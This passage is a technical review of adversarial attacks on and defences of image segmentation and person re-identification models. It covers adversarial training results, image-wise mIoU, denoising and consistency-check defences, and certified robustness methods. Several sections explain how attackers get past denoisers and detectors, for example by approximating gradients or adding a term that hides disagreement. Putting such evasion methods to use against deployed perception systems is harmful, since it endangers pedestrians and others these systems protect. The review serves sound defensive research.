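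| VOC, robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| VOC, ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| ADE20K, ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

The model in the first row trained only on attacked images and still ended up with no robustness, so removing the clean half of each batch is not always enough. Training also needs enough attack steps, enough epochs, or a good initialization for the backbone.

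With five steps, an ordinary backbone matches a robust one if it trains six times as long. So on PASCAL VOC, the robust backbone mostly saves computing time and doesn't raise the robustness that training can reach. This doesn't count the time needed to train the robust classifier, but several are free to download.

A PSPNet trained with PIR-AT also reaches a clean mIoU of 68.9 on PASCAL VOC, although all its training images are attacked. The fully trained PSPNets of Halmosi and colleagues scored 23 to 24. The two groups prepared and scored images differently, and Croce and colleagues trained with a smaller attack budget, more attack steps and a robust backbone, so it is hard to say which change helped most. Under SEA at 8/255, the PIR-AT PSPNet fell to 11.2, far below UPerNet's 34.6, so the choice of network also matters.

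ADE20K is much harder. An ordinary UPerNet has a clean mIoU of 41.1 on it. The version trained with PIR-AT for 128 epochs, using five attack steps, has a clean mIoU of 31.7, which falls to 4.9 under attack at 8/255. Segmenter, a transformer with less than half as many parameters, did slightly better under attack, with 33.3% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 5.3. Longer training of UPerNet with a robust backbone improved the clean scores but lowered pixel accuracy at 8/255 from 30.6% to 26.4%, which may be because the training attacks only went up to 4/255.

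An attacker without the model's weights does far less damage. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations at 8/255 on two other Segmenter models, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, and applied them to the PIR-AT model. Its pixel accuracy on ADE20K fell from 69.1% to 68.6% with perturbations from the ordinary model and to 63.1% with those from the adversarially trained one, compared with 33.3% in the white-box test. Computing perturbations on an adversarially trained model therefore seems to work better against a defended target.

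Later tests have supported the PASCAL VOC result. Under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, the same kind of UPerNet had 71.8% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 32.8, close to the original figures. The newer TsallisPGD did no better than SEA at this budget.

### What the score leaves out

Because the usual mIoU pools the pixels of the whole test set, a large object in one image can hide the loss of a small one in another. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also computed the score separately for each image and averaged the results:

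$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}},$$

where $n$ runs over the $N$ images and $c$ over the $C$ classes. A class that is neither in an image nor predicted there gives 0/0, so in practice the inner average has to skip it.

Suppose the street camera takes two frames of 500,000 pixels each, containing only road and the woman in the red coat. In the first she is close to the camera and fills 50,000 pixels. In the second she is far away and fills 500. An attack makes the model label the distant woman's pixels as road and changes no other labels.

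- **Pixel accuracy** is 999,500 out of 1,000,000, or 99.95%.
- **The usual mIoU** averages 50,000/50,500 for person and 949,500/950,000 for road, which gives 99.5%.
- **Image-wise mIoU** is 100% for the first frame. For the second it averages 0 for person and 99.9% for road, which gives about 50%, so the mean over both frames is 75%.

Only the last score shows that the woman has disappeared from half of the frames.

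The choice of score changes the verdict on PIR-AT. For the UPerNet with the ConvNeXt-T backbone, the ten attacks at 8/255 had these effects on PASCAL VOC:

| Score | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8 | 71.8 |
| Pixel accuracy, objects only | 86.4 | 53.0 |
| Usual mIoU | 72.1 | 32.8 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.1 | 13.2 |

A larger backbone didn't help, and image-wise mIoU under attack was 12.9. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that these models learn to preserve large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images support this, as the attacks delete small birds completely but leave much of a large bird.

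Lost objects may not explain the whole drop, though. Image-wise mIoU also falls sharply if an attack adds a few pixels of a class that isn't in the image, because that class then enters the average with an IoU of zero. Counting how many objects of each size disappear would separate the two effects.

Image-wise mIoU can also hide failures, because it scores each class as a whole rather than individual objects. If another pedestrian stood close to the camera in the second frame, the model could miss the distant woman and the IoU for person would barely change. The size-adjusted score that Cordts and colleagues proposed for Cityscapes would handle this better.

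### Newer training methods, older tests

Most of the newer training methods have not faced attacks as strong as these. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start from the idea that segmentation models use the surroundings of a pixel to correct errors. Their attack, EroSeg, first targets correctly labelled pixels about which the model is unsure, often near the edges of objects, and then spreads to more confident ones. At step $t$ it includes correct pixels whose confidence is below

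$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}.$$

The threshold is 0.91 at the first step and 0.98 at the third, so the attack soon reaches nearly every correct pixel. It also weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

With seven attack steps in training, EroSeg-AT gave a DeepLabV3 a clean mIoU of 71.5 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 65.8 for PGD training and 67.9 for SegPGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the model trained with EroSeg-AT scored 26.6, compared with 25.1 for PGD training and 24.6 for SegPGD training. The gain in clean accuracy is useful, but the gain in robustness is small and the test is weak. Song and colleagues tested the models with 10 and 20 steps of PGD and with an older attack designed for classifiers, and reported only the usual mIoU.

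EroSeg-AT's score also fell from 39.9 to 26.6 between 10 and 20 attack steps and had not levelled off. DDC-AT's score fell in the same way before longer attacks reduced it to zero. EroSeg-AT's training objective also combines clean and attacked images, so testing it with SEA or the ten attacks is even more necessary.

*FSPGD* (2025) presents an attack on the network's internal features. Models trained on its perturbations resisted unseen attacks at least as well as models trained on other attacks. This comparison can show which attack is more useful for training, but not how much robustness would remain under a stronger test. In another experiment, the attack was more effective than its rivals against models with standard adversarial training. Croce and colleagues tried their improved attack losses in training and found no advantage over plain cross-entropy, so a better attack isn't necessarily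 better for training.

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) trained networks on restyled images instead of attacked ones. They divided each training image into random cells and repainted cells in the styles of different paintings, while keeping the labels. Texture is then of little use for identifying the class, so the network has to rely more on shape. On Cityscapes, the method raised the share of clean accuracy that networks keep under attack by up to 58% for untargeted attacks and 61% for targeted ones. The convolutional network resisted attacks best when only a quarter or half of the cells were repainted, which also kept its clean mIoU close to normal.

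But Hamscher and colleagues attacked these models only with single-step FGSM. In tests by Gu and colleagues, an undefended PSPNet kept an mIoU of 36.8 on PASCAL VOC under FGSM but only 3.4 under 100 steps of PGD, so a model can do well under FGSM without being robust at all. There is much stronger evidence that repainting helps against blur and random noise. It doubled the average share of mIoU that the convolutional network kept under such damage, from 27% to 54%.

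*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares published results for PIR-AT and an earlier robust PSPNet and concludes that segmentation models still fall well short of being reliable under attack.

### Defences that leave the model alone

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to clean or reject attacked images instead. A denoiser cleans each image before it reaches an ordinary segmentation model. The denoiser may be an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild clean images from disturbed ones, or a Wiener filter, which weakens the frequencies where noise is strong compared with the image. Croce and colleagues object that the designers tested these defences only with limited attacks, and that stronger tests broke similar defences for image classifiers.

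An attacker who knows about the denoiser $g$ can treat it and the segmentation model $f$ as a single network and follow the gradient of $L(f(g(x)))$. If the denoiser has no useful gradient, the attacker can exploit the fact that its output looks much like its input. They run the denoiser normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

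This is only an approximation, but PGD needs little more than the right sign of the gradient for most colour values. If the denoiser is random, the attacker can average over several runs, as Arnab and colleagues did against JPEG compression and blurring.

Another approach is to detect attacks by checking whether the output is consistent. The spatial check described earlier, which compares the labels a model gives to overlapping crops of the same image, works well against perturbations that falsify the whole map. But it did little better than chance when the attack altered only static regions to hide moving objects. That attack was not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who wanted to avoid it could compute the perturbation over many random crops, so that the false labels agree wherever the crops overlap.

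A system can also compare different tasks. If one network estimates both classes and distances, the outline of the woman in the class map should match an edge in the depth map. An attack that erases her from the class map alone would leave a person-shaped object in the depth map, and the system could raise an alarm. The attacker's answer is to maximise

$$L_{seg}(x+\delta) - \mu\, D(x+\delta),$$

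where $D$ measures the disagreement that the detector looks for and $\mu$ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding it. One perturbation then has two jobs, which may require a larger budget. Halmosi and colleagues point out that an attacker can mislead several tasks or several models at once, and that the designers of these detectors acknowledge this. The adversarial manhole cover described earlier already fooled a depth model and a segmentation model with the same pattern.

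Some researchers hoped that training a network on several tasks would make it robust even without a detector. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Cityscapes, two such methods kept an mIoU of 38.4 and 30.3 under a two-step attack, compared with 26.2 for an undefended PSPNet and 50.2 for DDC-AT. Those scores are weak evidence of robustness, since DDC-AT's mIoU later fell to zero. Gu and colleagues also note that a strong attack can completely fool a model trained to estimate depth as well as classes.

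Xu and colleagues observe that detecting an attack does not correct the class map. A security guard can respond to an alarm by looking at the picture, but a car approaching the crossing must locate the woman some other way or stop.

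## Can robustness be guaranteed for a whole map or a ranking?

Researchers can guarantee the labels of most pixels in a segmentation map, but only against perturbations far smaller than those attackers use. Guarantees against patches cover sizes closer to realistic ones. For rankings, the best guarantee covers only the top match, and nobody appears to have demonstrated one for person re-identification.

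A guarantee, or certificate, covers every attack within its budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tests against known attacks can't promise this.

### Smoothing one label

Most certificates for large networks use randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. For a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

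$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\bigl(f(x+\eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If the most common label has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 75% of the cloud is on the correct side, that boundary is $0.67\sigma$ from the centre, and the attacker has to move the cloud that far before the wrong label can become the majority. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.17.

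Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates a lower bound from a sample. Even if all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which limits the radius to about 0.375 at this noise level. More noise can raise the radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

### Two million tests at once

Certifying each pixel of a segmentation map separately causes two problems. The certified radius for the whole map can be no larger than the smallest pixel radius, so one unstable pixel on the edge of an object can reduce it to zero. Errors also add up across pixels, which statisticians call the multiple-testing problem. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a Cityscapes frame with 2.1 million pixels could contain about 2,100 wrong certificates.

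Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, addressed both problems with a method called SegCertify:

1. Segment 10 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Segment 100 fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the count upwards.
3. For each pixel, calculate how likely such a high count would be if the class had a probability of only $\tau$, usually 0.75. This is the p-value.
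4. Correct for the number of pixels, then certify those that pass and abstain on the rest.
5. Report the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is the same for all certified pixels.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed error by the number of pixels. Each pixel in a Cityscapes frame would then need 98 of the 100 votes to pass, compared with 89 for a pixel tested alone. Fischer and colleagues preferred Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and relaxes the requirement slightly after each pixel that passes. Holm's correction certifies more pixels with the same overall error limit. With 99.9% confidence, every certified pixel in the image keeps its class under any perturbation within the radius.

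On 100 full-size Cityscapes images, SegCertify certified the correct class for 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17. It abstained on 11%, often where two classes meet, and took 93 seconds per image. The method first required training the network on noisy images, which lowered its ordinary accuracy from 97% to 91% and its mIoU from 81 to 57.

### Removing the noise, or accepting a vaguer label

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, removed most of the noise from each copy before segmenting it, so the segmentation network no longer needs training on noisy images. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. The certificate remains valid because smoothing can treat the denoiser and the segmentation network as a single function $f$. One denoising step worked better than many. With repeated steps,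 the model began to add content that wasn't in the original image, and in one picture a flower pot and a person reading disappeared.

The table gives the percentage of pixels certified with the correct class, followed by the percentage on which the method abstained. PASCAL-Context is a version of PASCAL VOC with labels for the whole scene, here in 59 classes.

| Method | Radius | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Context |
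|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size | 0.17 | 88 / 11 | 55 / 22 |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.34 | 34 / 40 | 17 / 41 |
| SegCertify, quarter width and height | 0.34 | 82 / 13 | 23 / 27 |
| SegCertify, quarter width and height | 0.82 | 77 / 20 | 10 / 61 |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.17 | 77 / 24 | 67 / 28 |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.34 | 65 / 36 | 54 / 40 |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.67 | 47 / 53 | 28 / 62 |

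Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points in accuracy over earlier methods, but their main comparison runs SegCertify on full-size images. On Cityscapes, the version of SegCertify that shrinks the image first does better than the denoiser at 0.34, since shrinking also removes noise. The denoiser only accepts images of 256 × 256 pixels, so a street scene loses much of its detail. On PASCAL-Context the denoiser is clearly ahead, partly because the segmentation network behind it is newer and more accurate.

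An abstention can discard useful information. Suppose the network labels a pixel "person" in half of the noisy copies and "rider" in the other half. SegCertify abstains, even though both labels mean the pixel belongs to a human. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the coarser class "human" instead. The method uses the first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap in probability between each pixel's two most probable classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the class it tests on the fresh copies.

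At a radius of 0.34, this reduced abstentions from 26% to 15% on Cityscapes and from 45% to 32% on COCO-Stuff, a dataset with 171 classes. Certifying everything as "object" would reduce them further but would be useless, so Anani and colleagues score each correct label by

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log K},$$

where $K$ is the number of fine classes and $G$ the number that the certified label covers. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, "human" covers two and scores 0.76. The average score on Cityscapes only rose from 0.41 to 0.44. For a car that has to decide whether to brake, though, "human" may be all the information it needs.

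Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, give a different kind of guarantee by shaping the noise to resemble the differences between similar images. On photographs of faces, they certified 84% of pixels at a noise setting where ordinary smoothing certified 27%. However, the same setting doesn't mean that the two methods certify against equally large perturbations. The guarantee also covers at most 500 directions of change, estimated from the 500 most similar images, and an attacker has no reason to stay within them.

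*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal inference, which derives bounds from a calibration sample. These bounds normally hold for new cases drawn in the same way as the sample, which is a weaker guarantee than covering whatever an attacker chooses.

### One perturbation has to serve every pixel

SegCertify tests each pixel as though the attacker could use the whole perturbation against it. But the attacker has only one perturbation for the entire image, and a perturbation that changes one pixel's predicted class may leave another pixel's prediction unchanged or make it more secure. A collective certificate uses this to bound how many pixels' predictions can change at once.

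Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, calculate such a certificate for Lipschitz networks. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by a length $\varepsilon$ can change its output by at most $L\varepsilon$. They built a version of DeepLabV3 from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so $L$ is 1 for the whole network. The output is a single vector containing the logits of all pixels.

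To flip a correctly classified pixel, the attacker has to close the gap between its two largest logits. The cheapest way is to lower one and raise the other by half the gap each, so the pixel's radius is

$$r_a = \frac{u_{a,\text{first}} - u_{a,\text{second}}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

A pixel that is already wrong has a radius of 0. Changes to different pixels affect separate parts of the output vector, so their squared lengths add up. A set $A$ of pixels can flip together only if

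$$\sum_{a \in A} r_a^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Finding the largest such set is a simple knapsack problem. Every pixel is worth the same, so the attacker takes the cheapest ones first. With five pixels and a budget of 0.35, the limit is $0.35^2 = 0.1225$:

| Pixel radius | Squared radius | Running total | Within 0.1225? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
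| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | No |

Separate certificates protect only the last pixel, the only one with a radius above 0.35. The collective certificate guarantees that at least two of the five stay correct, the last pixel and one other, but it doesn't identify the other. The attacker could flip the pixels with radii 0.3 and 0.1, whose squared radii total 0.10, but would then have too little budget left to flip the one with radius 0.2.

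The advantage of a collective certificate grows with the number of pixels. If 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, separate certificates guarantee none of their predictions against a perturbation budget of 0.1, but the collective certificate shows that at most 100 can flip.

Even this is pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can change each pixel's logits independently. An earlier collective method, LocalizedLP, gets tighter bounds by considering which parts of the image influence each pixel. According to Massena and colleagues, it needed 153,600 noisy samples and 1,204 seconds per image.

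The Lipschitz method certifies a 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes image in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than SegCertify. It guarantees 81.8% pixel accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. SegCertify reached 83.1% and 84.8% with enough samples. The Lipschitz guarantee is also absolute, while SegCertify's has a small chance of error.

The factor of 600 probably exaggerates the Lipschitz network's speed advantage. Doubling the number of noisy copies from 60 to 120 added only about three seconds to SegCertify's one-minute running time, so most of that minute isn't spent running the network. Fischer and colleagues' unoptimised code took about 30 seconds per image to calculate p-values. With 100 copies, a pixel can receive only 101 different vote counts, so a program could look up the p-values in a short table. The Lipschitz network would still be much faster, and fast enough for video.

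Gaining this speed reduces accuracy. Even when Massena and colleagues trained their network for accuracy alone, it had an mIoU of 51.8, compared with 64.6 for the same architecture without the constraint. The predictions of their accuracy-trained network were too fragile to certify at useful radii, so the network they certified is even less accurate.

The certificates are also much weaker for pedestrians than for the image as a whole. The guaranteed IoU for the "person" class falls from 47.4 without an attack to 31.8 at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8 at 0.1. Changing one colour value in one pixel by three brightness levels is enough to exceed a radius of 0.01. These are worst-case bounds, and a real attack may do less damage, but a guarantee of 82% pixel accuracy offers pedestrians almost no protection.

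### Patches with any pattern

A poster changes its part of the image too much for an ℓ2 certificate to cover. Patch certificates limit the patch's size but allow any pattern inside it. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues introduced the first patch certificate for segmentation, demasked smoothing, which works with any segmentation network and has two modes.

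In detection mode, the system keeps the network's ordinary class map and adds warnings. It hides one vertical strip of the image at a time, with enough overlap that at least one strip completely covers any patch of the permitted size. An inpainting model fills each strip with plausible content, and the network segments every version. A pixel gets a warning unless its label in every version matches the original map. The version that hides the patch is the same as it would be without an attack, so if a patch changes the label of a certified pixel, the label in that version will differ from the map and trigger a warning.

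Recovery mode is meant to produce the correct label despite the patch. The system divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five versions, each with a different set of every fifth column visible and the rest inpainted. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. If a pixel gets the correct label in all five versions of the clean image, it still gets that label in at least three under attack, so the majority vote is correct.

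The table gives results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on ADE20K. Recall is the share of a class's pixels that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes. Large classes, such as road and building, take up more than 20% of an image, on average, when they appear in it.

| | Detection, patch of 1% of the image | Recovery, patch of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without an attack | 53.1 | 24.9 |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
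| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Correct pixels with a false warning | 20.0% | – |

Recovery cuts clean mIoU by more than half, because the network has to work with images that are four-fifths reconstructed. Detection leaves the map intact, but a driver or guard who gets false warnings on a fifth of the correctly labeled pixels will soon ignore them. Small objects are difficult in both modes because a patch can cover a distant pedestrian entirely. When that happens, no method can recover the label from that image.

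Certification took roughly two seconds per image for recovery and four for detection on five graphics cards, which is too slow for a moving car. The guarantee also covers only one patch at a time, whereas Rossolini and colleagues used two in their attacks on Cityscapes images.

### What a guarantee for a ranking would mean

A guarantee for a ranking could be that the top match stays correct, that some correct match stays on the first page, or that average precision stays above a certain value. Guaranteeing the whole order would be pointless, because it makes no difference to an operator if two incorrect matches swap places at rank 900.

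Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, guarantee the top match. In re-ID terms, let $D(q,p)$ be the distance from the query's embedding to a picture of the right person, and $D(q,n)$ the distance to a picture of anyone else. The margin is

$$\Delta = \min_n D(q,n) - \min_p D(q,p).$$

If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than $\Delta/2$, the nearest correct picture gets less than $\Delta/2$ farther away and every picture of someone else gets less than $\Delta/2$ closer, so the top match remains correct.

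This is useful only if a small change to the image can't move the embedding far, which isn't true of an ordinary network. Since embeddings have no labels to vote on, RetrievalGuard averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. For embeddings of length one, a perturbation of length $r$ can move this average by at most $2\,(2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1)$, which gives a certified radius of

$$R = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{8}\right).$$

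In the earlier five-image gallery, the woman's pictures rank first and fourth. If their distances after smoothing are 0.5 and 1.0, and those of the three strangers are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2, the margin is 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is about 0.03, the same size as a change of eight brightness levels to a single colour value.

Estimating the average reduces the radius further. With 100,000 noisy copies, an embedding of 128 numbers and 99% confidence, the method subtracts about 0.07 from the margin. With 10,000 copies it would subtract 0.22, more than the whole margin in this example. Processing one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes. At that rate, the 3,368 queries in Market-1501 would take a week on one graphics card, although person crops are smaller than the images in this test.

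Wu and colleagues leave longer lists to future work, but the same inequality gives a simple bound for them. If an attack can move the query's embedding by at most 0.15, the woman's nearer picture ends up at most 0.65 away. Only the stranger who started at 0.7 can overtake it, so the picture stays in the top two. Her other picture could fall to last place. Average precision was 0.75 before the attack and can't drop below (1/2 + 2/5)/2, or 0.45.

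This bound has the same weakness as separate pixel certificates, because it assumes the worst case for every distance at once. An embedding that moves away from one picture of the woman may move closer to another. A collective certificate for rankings could account for this.

The bound also assumes that the gallery is unaltered. If the attacker can alter the gallery images as well as the query, and can move each embedding equally far, that distance must stay below $\Delta/4$ instead of $\Delta/2$. If the gallery might not contain the person, the system needs a guarantee that no image of someone else will come closer to the query than the match threshold.

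Certified metric learning protects a simpler part of the system, the learned distance. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) presents the first certified defence for nearest-neighbour classification with a Mahalanobis distance. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) trains such a distance so that a training example can move further without changing its nearest neighbour's label. In re-ID, these methods could apply to a distance learned on top of the embeddings, such as XQDA, but they wouldn't limit how far a change to the image moves the embedding. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* leaves non-linear distances, which deep networks compute, to future work.

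Wu and colleagues name re-ID as an application but test their method on photographs of products, birds and cars. Niazi and colleagues also include a retrieval test, which uses a photograph to find its caption, but they measure accuracy under random noise and don't certify the ranking.

### How the certified budgets compare with real attacks

Most attacks in earlier sections had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For an image with $d$ colour values, this allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to $(8/255)\sqrt{d}$. This limit is about 56 for a colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, more than 300 times the radius of 0.17 that SegCertify and the Lipschitz network certify. For a full Cityscapes frame, the limit is about 79, nearly 100 times the largest radius in the SegCertify table.

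Attacks don't always use their whole budget. The PGD perturbations in the SegTrans comparison changed colour values by about 3.3 levels on average (root mean square), which would give a length of 23 on the 1024 × 1024 image. But even a budget of a quarter of a brightness level was enough to ruin an undefended Cityscapes model, and that budget allows a length of about 2.5 on a full frame, three times the largest certified radius.

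Stronger noise can't close the gap, because with $\tau = 0.75$, a radius of 56 would require a $\sigma$ of about 82 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and nothing of the picture would remain. However, a model doesn't necessarily fail outside its certified radius. The best adversarially trained models resist much larger perturbations, but without a guarantee.

The gap is smaller for re-ID because the images are smaller. A budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with a length of about 4.9 on a 128 × 64 crop. With $\sigma = 1$, the margin of 0.2 in the example above would give a radius of 0.13 before the correction for sampling, about 40 times too small. Noise that strong would also make the woman hard to recognise, and her margin might disappear.

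Patch certificates come much closer to covering the attacks they address. The digital patches in the driving experiments covered about 2% to 4% of a Cityscapes frame, and demasked smoothing's detection mode still worked well on ADE20K with patches covering 5% of the image. But a poster takes up more of the image as a car approaches it, and eventually exceeds any fixed size limit.

Masking would be harder to use against adversarial clothing. A large print can take up nearly half the width of a person crop, so a strip wide enough to hide it would also hide most of the person.
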